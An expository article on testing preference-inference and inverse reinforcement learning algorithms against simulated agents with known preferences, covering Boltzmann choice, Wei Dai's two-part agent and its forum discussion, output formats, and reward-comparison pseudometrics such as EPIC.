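# Testing preference-inference algorithms on simulated agents whose preferences are known

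## Why test on an artificial agent instead of a person?

Preference inference means working out what an agent wants by looking at its actions, or at the comparisons it makes when asked. Economists use it to predict how people will respond to a tax or a price they have never faced. Machine-learning researchers use it to give a robot or a program a goal that nobody has managed to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published machine-learning application they know of is a route-recommendation system for Google Maps, which Barnes and colleagues fitted to 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Developers of language models similarly fit a score to human judgements about which of two answers is better, then train the model to produce answers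 that score well.

When an algorithm infers preferences from people's choices, it is hard to check whether its estimates are right. Trip records, for example, show which roads drivers took, but nobody has a separate record of how much each driver minded hills. Researchers therefore often run the algorithm on a test agent, an artificial agent whose preferences and decision procedure they have specified themselves. Those preferences serve as the ground truth, and researchers can compare the algorithm's output with them directly.

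### Preferences, utilities and rewards

A preference is an agent's comparative evaluation of options, such as preferring X to Y. Theorists usually require an agent's preferences to meet two standard conditions, completeness and transitivity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y for the agent, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

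Real people seem to violate both completeness and transitivity. Someone may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda, but that doesn't necessarily mean she is indifferent. The encyclopedia illustrates a failure of transitivity with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she starts with A and will pay ten cents for any swap to a stamp she prefers, a dealer can give her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She then has A again and is 30 cents poorer.

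An algorithm that pools choices from different occasions also needs the preferences to stay the same, but a person's preferences may change over time. She can prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If she is still as impatient when day 50 arrives, she will choose the one apple after all. Preferences may also change with context, meaning any circumstance, such as wording, time or mood, that changes what an agent chooses among the same options. For example, a patient might accept an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate and refuse it when the surgeon mentions a 10% death rate.

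Some apparent inconsistencies disappear when the options are described in more detail, though. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a dinner guest called Erna declines an apple when it is the last fruit in the basket, but takes the apple when the basket also holds an orange. She declines the last fruit out of politeness, so her choices are consistent if "the last piece of fruit" and "one piece among several" count as different options. Whoever builds a test agent has to decide in this much detail what the options are.

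A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers more. It can represent a set of preferences only if they are complete and transitive. The stamp collector's utilities would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Even when a utility function exists, its numbers may represent only the ranking, in which case utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same preferences as utilities of 1, 2 and 100.

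Theorists give the gaps a meaning by asking about gambles as well as certain outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences over gambles meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the probability-weighted average of a single utility function. The conditions are completeness, transitivity, continuity (roughly, a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can always be outweighed) and independence (mixing the same third prospect into two gambles does not change which one is better). In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions holds for the human judgements that developers collect, because people's preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the material is complex, and have many dimensions that developers reduce to one number. Lambert asserts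 this without measuring how large each failure is.

A reward function applies the same idea to behaviour that unfolds over time. It gives a number to each step, and the agent aims for a high total, often with later steps counting slightly less than earlier ones. In Rawat and Rust's chess example, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A policy specifies the probability that the agent takes each available action in each situation. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that produces a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed actions.

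### Why the algorithm needs a choice model

An agent's behaviour depends on its preferences, its beliefs and its mistakes. A woman who walks out into the rain without an umbrella may like getting wet, may have trusted a bad forecast, or may have forgotten the umbrella. An algorithm that observes only the walk cannot distinguish these explanations without a choice model, which is an assumption about how preferences, beliefs and mistakes together produce behaviour.

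Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, define a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A rational planner always returns a policy with the highest expected total reward, and they call a planner irrational if it falls short of that for even one reward function. Inference then means finding the reward functions that make the observed behaviour likely, given the assumed planner.

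By far the most common assumption is Boltzmann choice, in which an agent picks better options more often, but not always. The probability that the agent picks option A is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta u(A)}}{\sum_{X} e^{\beta u(X)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options on offer and β, the rationality constant, sets how strongly the choice follows the utilities. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows without limit it always picks the best option. With two options the formula simplifies to

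$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. If tea has a utility of 1 for some agent, coffee a utility of 0, and β is 1, the agent picks tea with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A gap of 2 would raise that to about 0.88. Adding 5 to both utilities would change nothing, since only the gap enters the formula.

The same formula applies to an agent that acts step by step. The utility of an action is then the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for algorithms that learn from comparisons, applies the formula to pairs of short clips of a simulated robot, using the total reward in each clip as its utility.

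The tea drinker takes coffee 27% of the time, which can be interpreted in two ways. Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, usually say that the agent picks its best option every time, but that the observer cannot see some of what it cares about on a given day. Chan and colleagues treat the same randomness as noise in the decision. Choosing coffee reflects a real, passing taste under the first interpretation and is a mistake under the second, but the formula and predicted frequencies are the same. The frequencies alone therefore cannot show which interpretation is right for a person, but an experimenter who wrote a test agent's code knows which one is right for that agent.

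### The four steps of the test

The test itself is simple to describe.

1. The experimenter specifies an agent. This covers its preference structure (everything about what it wants: its rankings, their strengths, and how they vary with context, time or internal part) and the procedure by which it chooses, biases included.
2. The agent acts, or answers questions, and the experimenter records the behaviour.
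3. The algorithm receives the record and returns an estimate of the preferences.
4. The experimenter compares that estimate with the specification.

The tea drinker is about the simplest case. The experimenter sets the utility gap to 1 and lets the agent choose 1,000 times, and it picks tea on, say, 730 of them. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 can estimate the gap by taking the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(730/270), which is about 0.99 and close to the true value of 1. With only ten choices, the estimate would be much less reliable, since seven teas would give 0.85 and eight would give 1.39.

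If the agent is changed so that it mistakenly reports the opposite of its choice 10% of the time, it will report tea on about 68% of occasions. An algorithm that still assumes plain Boltzmann choice will then estimate a gap of about 0.78, and more data will only bring its estimate closer to that wrong value. The error comes from misspecification, a mismatch between the choice model that the algorithm assumes and the one that produced the behaviour. The experimenter spots the error at once because the agent's gap was set to 1. If the same answers had come from a person, 0.78 would have looked like a good estimate for somebody with a slightly weaker taste for tea.

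The experimenter decides how much information about the agent to give the algorithm in step 3. Chan and colleagues give it the agent's true planner in some experiments and a wrong one in others. This separates two sources of error that would be mixed together in data from people. The behaviour may carry little information about the reward, and the algorithm may draw the wrong conclusions from the information it does carry.

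### What a person cannot supply

Chan and colleagues found that inference with a wrong choice model can be worse than no inference at all. They tested simulated agents, though they say they would ideally have recruited human subjects. One of their two reasons for simulating is that an experimenter can't choose a person's irrationality. People have a mixture of biases, some of which psychologists have yet to discover, so nobody can recruit one group whose only bias is short-sightedness and another whose only bias is optimism. In a simulation, the experimenter can strengthen one bias at a time while holding the reward function fixed.

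The other reason is that people's true reward functions are unknown, and estimating them requires assumptions that themselves need testing. Suppose experimenters wanted to score the algorithm on how well it predicted people's true reward functions from their behaviour. They would first need to know those reward functions. If they inferred them from behaviour, they would be relying on a choice model, which is what the experiment is meant to test. If they asked people, they would be relying on an assumption about how people report what they want, and biases can affect reports too. If their assumption was wrong, the experimenters would, in the paper's words, "remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences", and they could not detect the error from the scores.

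Researchers can hide some of a person's choices and check whether the algorithm predicts them. This is a reasonable test of prediction but a weaker test of whether the algorithm has found the person's preferences, because, as Rawat and Rust stress, more than one reward function can account for the same behaviour. An algorithm could predict every hidden choice with the wrong reward function, and the mistake would become apparent only when the person met a situation unlike the ones in the data.

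Lee and colleagues, whose experiments showed that learning algorithms often do poorly when a simulated teacher gives wrong answers, also point out that researchers can't access a human's reward function. They add speed as a reason, though they don't mention the choice of bias. A benchmark is useful only if researchers can run many algorithms through it. People answer slowly, whereas a program that has the reward function can compare two clips immediately.

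Testing on an artificial agent sacrifices some realism. Earlier researchers often simulated teachers who were always right, and Lee and colleagues object that nobody is like that. Their own simulated teachers make slips, give too much weight to the end of a clip, or decline to answer when both clips are poor. Lee and colleagues vary one fault at a time to make its effect visible, and they concede that a teacher with a single fault may not match any real person. The simplicity that lets an experimenter know exactly what is wrong with a test agent also makes the agent less like the people the algorithm is meant for.

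### Inference, extrapolation and disputed answers

So far the algorithm has only done inference, recovering preferences the agent already has, such as the gap of 1 from the tea drinker's choices. Extrapolation means working out what an agent would prefer in new situations, or if it were better informed and more consistent. For example, Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then computed what would happen under other tax rates.

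An experimenter can easily check extrapolation to new situations by putting the test agent in one and watching what it does. Extrapolation to a better-informed or more consistent agent is harder to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson's account of "ideally considered" preferences, which are those a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. It adds that there seems to be no easy way to determine these from a person's actual preferences and circumstances. Having the agent's code helps only partly. Correcting a false belief might take one line, but the stamp collector's cycle can be broken by removing any one of its three preferences. Each removal leaves a different stamp ranked first, and her preferences among the stamps don't determine which one to remove.

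Tests correspondingly fall into two kinds. In an agreed-answer test, everyone agrees on which of the specified preferences the algorithm should return. For example, one of Lee and colleagues' teachers picks the clip with the higher total reward but reports the wrong clip 10% of the time, and nobody would count those errors as part of what the teacher wants. In a disputed-answer test, the agent's workings are just as fully known, but people disagree about what counts as its preferences. An agent might smoke at every opportunity while its code also contains a preference not to prefer smoking. Some people would treat that second preference as the agent's real one, and others would treat it as one preference among several.

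That last item is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences or how they should be combined. Disputes can arise even without a meta-preference. For example, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed an agent whose two parts have different preferences. More observation would not settle such disputes, because the whole program can already be inspected. Someone has to defend a view of what a preference is before marking an algorithm's answer right or wrong.

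## What are the preferences of an agent whose parts want different things?

Wei Dai published his two-part agent in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (Dai, 2009), posted that December on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. Some members hoped that a powerful AI could one day extract or extrapolate people's preferences into a consistent form and act on the result. Dai gave them his agent, which is much simpler than a person, to consider first. He asked what their algorithms would return for it and whether the answers would match their intuitions. He acknowledged that nobody had such an algorithm yet, so he also offered the agent as a basis for discussing how to design one.

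### How the two parts work

The agent consists of two sub-agents, a hidden one that represents the unconscious side of a human mind and an acting one that represents the conscious side. Each has its own terminal values, meaning things it wants for their own sake.

The hidden part's terminal values are health, sex, status and power, and Dai supposes that a fairly simple utility function could represent them. They never change, although the hidden part may change its strategy for satisfying them. It has no direct control over what the agent does. It can only influence the acting part, in two ways:

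- It can give the acting part pleasure or pain, for example pleasure when the acting part finds something tasty to eat.
- It can rewrite the acting part's terminal values, which Dai calls performing surgery on them. It might make the acting part obsessed with number theory, for example, because a mathematician can gain status.

The acting part wants pleasure, the avoidance of pain, and whatever else the hidden part has programmed it to want. It chooses everything the agent does and says, but it normally doesn't know what the hidden part is doing. Pleasures and pains seem to follow certain events, and it learns to anticipate them. Its interests also sometimes change for no reason it can see. The number theorist may suddenly decide that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and go into politics and philanthropy, because the hidden part has found a better route to status and power. Dai later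 said he had been thinking of Bertrand Russell.

The two kinds of control can produce the same behaviour from different preferences. One commenter recalled giving up computer games when the hidden part "realized" that they brought no real-world status and cut off the pleasure. This is the first kind of control, which doesn't change the acting part's values. The player still wants pleasure but no longer gets it from games. Under the second kind, the player would have stopped wanting to play even though the games were still fun. An observer who saw only that the player had quit could not tell which kind of control was responsible.

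### What the agent has in common with people

Dai lists four human traits that the model explains. The first is that the agent wants pleasure but refuses to be "wire-headed" (to have a device stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly), and can't quite say why. A wire-headed agent would have little chance of sex, status or power, so the hidden part has given the acting part a terminal value against wire-heading.

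The agent also sincerely denies seeking status. It says it loves mathematics for its own sake, which is true of the part that speaks. Similarly, before it has power, it can honestly say that it wants power only for altruistic reasons, but it often drops the altruism once its position is secure. On this model, the hidden part supplied the altruism while it was useful and removed it afterwards.

Finally, such agents can have interests as varied as abstract art, model trains and astronomy. Dai thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, had explained why human values are complicated, but not why they differ so much from person to person or why they seem to change for no reason. In Dai's model, all these interests serve the same few hidden values.

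Dai fitted the model to familiar observations, so its fit is weak evidence that people work this way. Michael Vassar, a commenter, doubted that a status-seeking hidden part would choose mathematics. He thought human obsessions were more plausibly misfirings of a general system that responds to social encouragement with sustained attention, since societies need people to practise many unnatural tasks. He also argued that the hidden part can't switch pain off when that would serve its goals, because if it could, torture wouldn't hurt. Dai said the model ignores akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement. These are problems for the model as psychology, but it can still be used as a test agent.

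### Three candidate answers

Suppose an algorithm examines the number theorist in year 1 and again in year 10, after the move into politics. To keep the comparison simple, the table leaves out pleasure, pain and the hidden part's other values.

| | Year 1 | Year 10 | Dai's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the acting part values | Number theory | Politics | |
| What the hidden part values | Status | Status | |
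| **Answer for the whole agent** | Status, with number theory as a means to it | Status, with politics as a means to it | Perhaps only conscious beings count morally, and the acting part is the conscious one; it is also in charge day to day |
| **Answer for the acting part alone** | Number theory | Politics | The answer depends on when the algorithm looks |
| **Answer for a compromise** | Some mixture of status and number theory | Some mixture of status and politics | He is not sure he understands the rationale |

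The argument for the whole-agent answer is that the acting part looks like a subroutine. As Dai points out, any mind contains many subroutines with subgoals of their own, and if someone examined one in isolation, its subgoal would look like a terminal value. Nobody would count that subgoal among the mind's true preferences, so on this argument the acting part's love of number theory shouldn't count among the agent's true preferences either.

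One of his two reasons is that the acting part is supposed to be conscious and the hidden part isn't, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. Dai noted that Scott Alexander, another writer on the forum, had already defended this position by arguing that conscious minds can be rational, can be informed by morality and have experiences. The economist Robin Hanson, whose writings had inspired Dai's model, had objected that calling the conscious goals the person's own goals assumes the answer.

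A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *why only conscious preferences matter*, defends a similar view with a more careful definition. A preference counts as conscious if a sentient being can consciously experience it, even if the being isn't thinking about it at the moment. Most people's preference for staying alive is conscious in this sense, because danger or a passing remark can bring it to mind. The hidden part's desire for status is a borderline case under this definition. The acting part doesn't feel that desire but could learn of it from someone else, and it is unclear whether that counts as experiencing it.

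Dai's second reason is that the acting part runs the agent day to day and might overthrow the hidden part. It could write an altruistic AI and run it before the hidden part could delete the altruism. An ordinary subroutine can't overthrow the program it belongs to, so the comparison with subroutines is weak at best. But this shows only that the acting part is powerful, and it would take a further argument to show that its preferences are the agent's.

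If the algorithm returns only the preferences of the part that is acting, it returns number theory in year 1 and politics in year 10. This randomness seems wrong to Dai. An AI that acted on the year 1 answer would devote the agent's life to number theory, which the agent was going to abandon.

Dai attributed the compromise to Hanson and asked readers to explain it. The compromise doesn't remove the dependence on dates, since half of the mixture still changes. It also needs a weight for each part. Suppose that in year 1 the agent can either publish a deep proof anonymously or give a popular lecture on easy mathematics. The acting part gives the proof a utility of 10 and the lecture 4, while the hidden part gives the proof 0 and the lecture 8. If the hidden part has weight w and the acting part has weight 1 − w, the lecture wins when

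$$4(1-w) + 8w > 10(1-w)$$

which happens when w is above about 0.43. With equal weights the agent should give the lecture, and with a weight of 0.4 on the hidden part it should publish the proof. Nothing in Dai's description of the agent fixes w.

The three answers conflict only when somebody wants to act on the agent's behalf and has to decide what would count as giving it what it wants. Prediction doesn't require choosing among them. An observer needs the acting part's current values to predict what the agent will do tomorrow, and the hidden part's values as well to predict a change of career.

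### The replies

Asked to explain compromise, Hanson said that the hidden part is slow and imprecise at noticing and adjusting the acting part's values, and that the acting part suffers because it can't predict the changes. Both would do better if the acting part held values closer to the hidden part's, because those values would need adjusting less often. For example, if the number theorist had valued being an admired thinker from the start, the move into politics might not have required any change in values. The acting part could also keep its illusion of control, which matters to it but not to the hidden part. The one large drawback Hanson saw was that the gap between the two sets of values helps convince other people to associate with the agent, so closing it could make the agent more honest but less popular.

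Dai found this reasonable for two parts that have to get along from day to day. But he asked whether the acting part would have an ethical obligation to respect the hidden part's preferences if it could take over completely, for example by creating a powerful AI with values it specified. Hanson answered that neither part can function without the other, so a complete takeover would require redesigning the human mind, and he had no reliable opinions about so large a space of possibilities. That left the original question open, because an AI that acts on extracted preferences could be the kind of takeover Dai had in mind, and Hanson had explained only how the parts might live together without one.

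Hanson also thought that a better model would let the hidden part alter the acting part's beliefs, along with stored combinations of beliefs and values. This would make even the acting-part answer harder to state. For example, the acting part might sincerely want to help the poor, and the hidden part might have planted the belief that becoming a minister is the best way to help them. The algorithm would need a rule for whether to correct that belief before reporting what the agent wants. Other commenters disagreed about how far anyone can separate a person's beliefs from their desires.

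Vassar asked why randomness should be an objection. People who want something for its own sake keep wanting it even if chance influenced what they came to want, and they usually endorse this on reflection. He thought romantic relationships were the clearest case. The comparison works well for the number theorist in year 1, who has no reason to value mathematics less after learning how the interest arose, but less well for an algorithm that has to choose between the preferences of year 1 and year 10. A better comparison there would be someone who falls in love with a different person every ten years and asks a friend to arrange one permanent marriage.

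A commenter called wedrifid denied that any extraction was objectively right, and said that the answer is "determined by our own arbitration". If he were the acting part, he would extract the acting part's preferences, and include the hidden part's only as far as the acting part cared about them. If he met an alien species built like this, he might pick whichever part's preferences he found more appealing. In a related argument, Vassar said that because people are the acting part and also design the AI, whatever they choose to do is already an extraction of their preferences. If wedrifid is right, a test on this agent can't produce an impartial score, because two experimenters with different sympathies could score the same output differently without either making a mistake.

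Yudkowsky wanted more detail before answering. He asked whether the acting part was literally conscious and the hidden part literally not. Dai said readers could assume so, although in real life nobody knows, and the hidden part might be conscious but unable to speak. Yudkowsky also asked whether the acting part might want to help him if it had power over him, while the hidden part would simply use him or take him apart. Dai replied that the acting part's attitude would depend on its values when they met, and that the hidden part might help too if helping earned it status or power from others.

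Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if someone told the acting part about the hidden part and asked it what should be done. Dai said he didn't know and that this was one of his own questions. The question is about a meta-preference, which Dai's specification of the agent doesn't include. An experimenter could easily add one, such as a rule that the acting part rejects any value it learns was planted. But the hidden part can write values into the acting part, so it could have written that rule too. People who distrust the love of number theory on those grounds would have the same reason to distrust the rule.

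Yudkowsky later said he found it easier to think of a human being as an acting part with no hidden part behind it. He argued that pleasure, pain and subtle influences on belief do control people, but no coherent planner directs them. They are left over from natural selection and make little sense outside the environment in which humans evolved. In his view, natural selection has no moral authority, so nobody needs to extract its preferences. He still considered subconscious influences important, but as components of the acting part, no more removable than the cerebellum. Dai objected that he had defined the hidden part as the unconscious mind, not as evolution, and asked what else could be changing people's interests in such an apparently purposeful way. Yudkowsky may be right about people, but his view doesn't answer the question about Dai's agent, which is defined as having a coherent hidden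 planner.

Another commenter, pjeby, thought the mistake was to treat either part as an agent. He compared the conscious side of a person to the graphics chip in a computer, and described it as mostly an observer, abstract reasoner and spokesperson that tends to claim credit for what the rest of the mind does. He considered the question of whose preferences are real to be a confusion, like asking how people can have free will in a deterministic universe. Others replied that Dai was asking a moral question about a simplified agent, not trying to model a human. But pjeby thought the model's human-like labels would still mislead anyone who drew moral conclusions from it.

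The sharpest disagreement was, in effect, about whether a child's change in values should be judged by the child or by the adult he becomes. A commenter called whpearson asked readers to imagine that the agent is a boy. If an AI extracted the acting part's preferences and protected them from change, the boy would forever value sweets and Xbox games and think girls were icky. People generally believe that their goals improve as they grow up, so whpearson proposed letting the hidden part keep its control until the agent reaches maturity. Roko, another commenter, replied that being left alone would be good for the boy. Roko was glad to no longer have those values, but said that the changes had been a disaster, "tantamount to death", for the person he had been 15 years earlier.

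Everyone in this discussion had the same complete description of the agent's mechanism, but they still disagreed about its preferences. The discussion was an informal exchange among forum members, and nobody ran an algorithm. Some of the disagreement came from commenters who changed the model, such as Yudkowsky and pjeby, or from the missing meta-preference. But whpearson and Roko did not dispute how the boy's mind works, and Vassar could accept that the acting part's values depend on the date while denying that this matters. A few commenters also debated whether a physical description of an agent can determine its preferences at all.

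### Scott Alexander's version

Alexander (2010), in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, revised the model to cover akrasia. His most important change was to give the unconscious part control of the agent's actions and leave the conscious part in charge of speech. One of his reasons is that when an experimenter stimulates someone's brain with magnetic pulses to make part of their body move, the person will invent a plausible reason for having moved.

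In his account, the conscious part works like a public relations agency. The unconscious part wants sex, status and survival, but admitting this makes a poor impression in polite society, and most people are bad at lying. So the mind separates off a conscious part, convinces it that it has only admirable goals, and lets it do the talking, and nobody detects a lie because that part believes what it says.

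If the unconscious part then ignored those admirable goals completely, other people would notice that the agent never kept its word, and eventually the conscious part would notice too. The unconscious part therefore pursues the goals far enough to keep everyone convinced. How far it goes depends on how useful the reputation is, how much an act would strengthen it, and what the agent would have to give up. In one of Alexander's examples, a man in love with a woman who admires environmentalists will give a few dollars to the World Wildlife Fund, but he won't if the minimum donation is $1,000. He may also give when she isn't there, because his conscious part would become suspicious if he gave only in front of her. The conscious part experiences akrasia when the unconscious part won't go any further. Alexander thinks this explains only one type of akrasia, and he attributes another to the kind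 of impatience that makes people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow.

He also describes crossing the street to avoid a beggar. This puzzled him, since either he wanted beggars to have his money or he didn't. On his model, the unconscious part wants to keep the money, and an open refusal would damage the conscious part's belief in its own compassion. Crossing the street keeps the money and protects that belief, as long as the conscious part doesn't think about why it is crossing. An algorithm would therefore need to treat keeping the money after being asked and keeping it without being asked as different options, as with the dinner guest and her last apple.

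Moving control of the actions greatly changes what an algorithm would find. In Dai's agent the same part acts and speaks, so the agent's answers at any given date should match its choices. In Alexander's they come from different parts. An algorithm that asked his agent questions would learn about its concern for rainforests, and one that watched it spend money would mostly learn about sex, status and survival. The second algorithm could still mistake a small donation, made to maintain a reputation, for evidence of a small concern for rainforests. Comparing public with private donations would only partly correct the error, because the agent also gives in private to convince itself. Alexander's change also removes one of Dai's arguments for favoring the conscious part. If that part controls only speech, it isn't in charge day to day and would find it much harder to overthrow anything, so the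 case for its preferences has to rest on its being conscious.

Alexander admitted that he couldn't predict when the conscious part would openly criticise the unconscious one, as when people who know flying is safe complain that their "stupid brain" panics at the airport. A commenter called BenP said that without a plausible account of how the two parts evolved, a theorist could give them whatever motives would fit the data. Another, cousin_it, drew the testable prediction that people should suffer less akrasia when their reputation depends on reaching a goal than when it depends only on being seen to work towards it. Looking back on his own life, he wasn't sure this was true.

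JanetK, also replying to Alexander, rejected the division into two parts. In JanetK's view, a person has one mind that perceives, remembers and decides, and is aware of only some of this activity. JanetK had experienced akrasia too, and took it to show only that one mind can be conflicted. If so, an algorithm would not have to decide whose preferences to extract, but it would still have to handle conflicts among one agent's preferences.

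## What should the algorithm return, and how is it scored?

The form of an algorithm's output determines what it can express about an agent with conflicting preferences and how an experimenter can score it. Many algorithms return a single utility or reward function, which can't represent the conflicts. Others return something less specific, such as a set of functions or a partial ranking.

### What the algorithm can return

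The stamp collector always picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If an algorithm assumes Boltzmann choice, observes each pair equally often and returns one utility function, the best-fitting utilities are all equal, because each stamp wins one pairing and loses one. Equal utilities wrongly imply that she picks at random, so the algorithm returns the same output for her as for someone who doesn't care about stamps.

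Returning a single reward function can mislead even when the agent is consistent. Infinitely many reward functions can explain an agent's demonstrations, however many the algorithm observes (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, *Reward Compatibility*, 2025). To return one, the algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them. Economists often set the reward for doing nothing to zero, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each situation. Any such rule is a convention, so the experimenter must also apply it to the test agent's reward function before comparing the two functions.

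A probability distribution over functions can mean two things. If an algorithm gives 70% probability to functions that rank tea above coffee, that figure may represent uncertainty about a fixed taste, or an estimate that the agent's taste favours tea on 70% of days. More data should reduce the uncertainty but not the variation in the agent's taste. Neither interpretation fits the stamp collector, because any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of her three choices. No mixture of rankings can therefore give those choices an average probability above two-thirds.

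An algorithm can also return one function, or one distribution, for each context. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) tested this on simulated drivers crossing a grid of streets. The drivers' dislike of each stretch of road varied at random, with a distribution that depended on the road's features, and they took the route they disliked least. The algorithm received only the features and the share of trips that used each stretch. The researchers then used its estimates to assign drivers to riders, and compared the expected cost of the assignment under the estimated and the true preferences. The squared difference was on average 2.4 to 114 times smaller than for a method that knew the drivers' true average preferences but ignored their variation.

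A separate function for each wording of the risk describes the patient's reversal exactly, but the functions don't show which one a doctor should act on, or what the patient would choose under a third wording. The contexts can also be too narrow. If each pair of stamps counts as its own context, three functions fit the collector's choices perfectly but don't predict which stamp she would take if a dealer offered all three.

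The algorithm could also return the set of all reward functions compatible with the data. For an agent that makes no mistakes, Lazzati and colleagues define this set as every reward function under which the agent's policy earns the highest possible total reward. For an imperfect agent, the set contains every function under which the policy falls short of that total by an amount within a stated range. If the stamp collector makes no mistakes, only functions that value all three stamps equally are compatible with her choices. If each choice may be up to 1 worse than the alternative, the set includes utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C, but also the opposite ranking, with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1.

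More evidence can narrow the set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) computes a compatible set for each of several imperfect demonstrators, using a stated limit on how imperfect each one is, and keeps only the reward functions that appear in every set. Adding a demonstrator therefore never enlarges the final set. The paper also constructs cases in which two standard methods that return one function keep a fixed error, while the guaranteed bound on its own method's error can be made arbitrarily small. The guarantee depends on the stated limits being right, because a demonstrator worse than its stated limit could rule out the true reward function. A function that gives the same reward to everything always stays in the set, because every policy is optimal under it.

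Lazzati and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, algorithms can't learn the compatible set efficiently when the number of situations is very large. They propose grading any proposed reward function by how close the agent's total reward comes to the highest total possible under that function, instead of classing the function as compatible or not.

A partial ordering ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. An algorithm could derive one from a compatible set by discarding the constant function, which would otherwise prevent any ranking, and then ranking X above Y only when every remaining function does. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel instead build an ordering from choices that no change of context reverses. Leaving pairs unranked suits the person who can't compare the pyramids with the panda, and it avoids inventing a ranking for the stamp collector.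 But the ordering alone doesn't distinguish a cycle from an inability to compare or a shortage of data. It also doesn't show how strong each preference is, so it can't settle most choices between gambles.

Finally, the algorithm can ask the agent a question, in words or by setting up a new choice. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a game in which a leader commits to a way of playing and a follower responds. It proves that if the leader always plays the same way, even infinitely many observations may not reveal enough about the follower's reward for the leader to play well. The paper's algorithm therefore varies the leader's play to get more informative responses, and the leader's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds. An algorithm could also ask the stamp collector which of her three preferences she would give up. Her answer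 would be new evidence about a meta-preference, but it might depend on the wording, as the patient's does. In Scott Alexander's two-part agent, only the part that controls speech would reply.

### Why an exact match is the wrong standard

When the output is one reward function, the obvious test is whether it equals the test agent's. But functions with different numbers can favour exactly the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doubles every total and leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best policy also survives a change now known as potential shaping. This assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state and replaces the reward R with

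$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step later is worth now.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and an agent walks from home to a corner and then to a café, where it receives 10 and the walk ends. Its discounted total is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Give the corner a potential of 5, and home and the café potentials of 0. The agent now earns 4.5 for the step to the corner and 5 for the step to the café, so its total is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. An agent that turns back at the corner gains 4.5 and then loses 5, which discounts to 4.5, so the gain and loss cancel.

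Without the subtraction in the formula, the agent would earn 4.5 every time it reached the corner and nothing for going home again. Walking back and forth forever would be worth about 23.7, compared with 13.5 for going to the café, so the agent would never go to the café. Ng and colleagues showed that potential shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes that are safe without further assumptions about the environment.

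The numerical distance between two reward functions doesn't reliably show how similarly they rank policies. As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out in *STARC* (2023), multiplying a reward function by 1,000 moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are almost identical numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders.

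Scale can still matter for predicting how often a Boltzmann agent makes each choice. At the same β, a tea drinker with a larger utility gap picks tea more often, so a score that ignores scale leaves out information needed for that prediction.

### EPIC and STARC

Researchers have instead looked for a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero between two functions that aren't identical. This lets them treat functions as equivalent even if their numbers differ (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025). Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed one such pseudometric, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020).

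EPIC first removes any potential shaping by converting each reward function to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,m(s') - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

Here m(s) is the average reward for a step out of s when both the action and the next state are random, and m̄ is the average of m over random states. If shaping raises the potential of s, the reward for every step out of s falls by the same amount, and so does m(s). Subtracting m(s) therefore cancels the change. The other terms cancel the effect of shaping at s′ and any constant added to every reward.

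The experimenter then samples many steps, evaluates both standardised functions on them and computes their correlation ρ. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so the distance does too.

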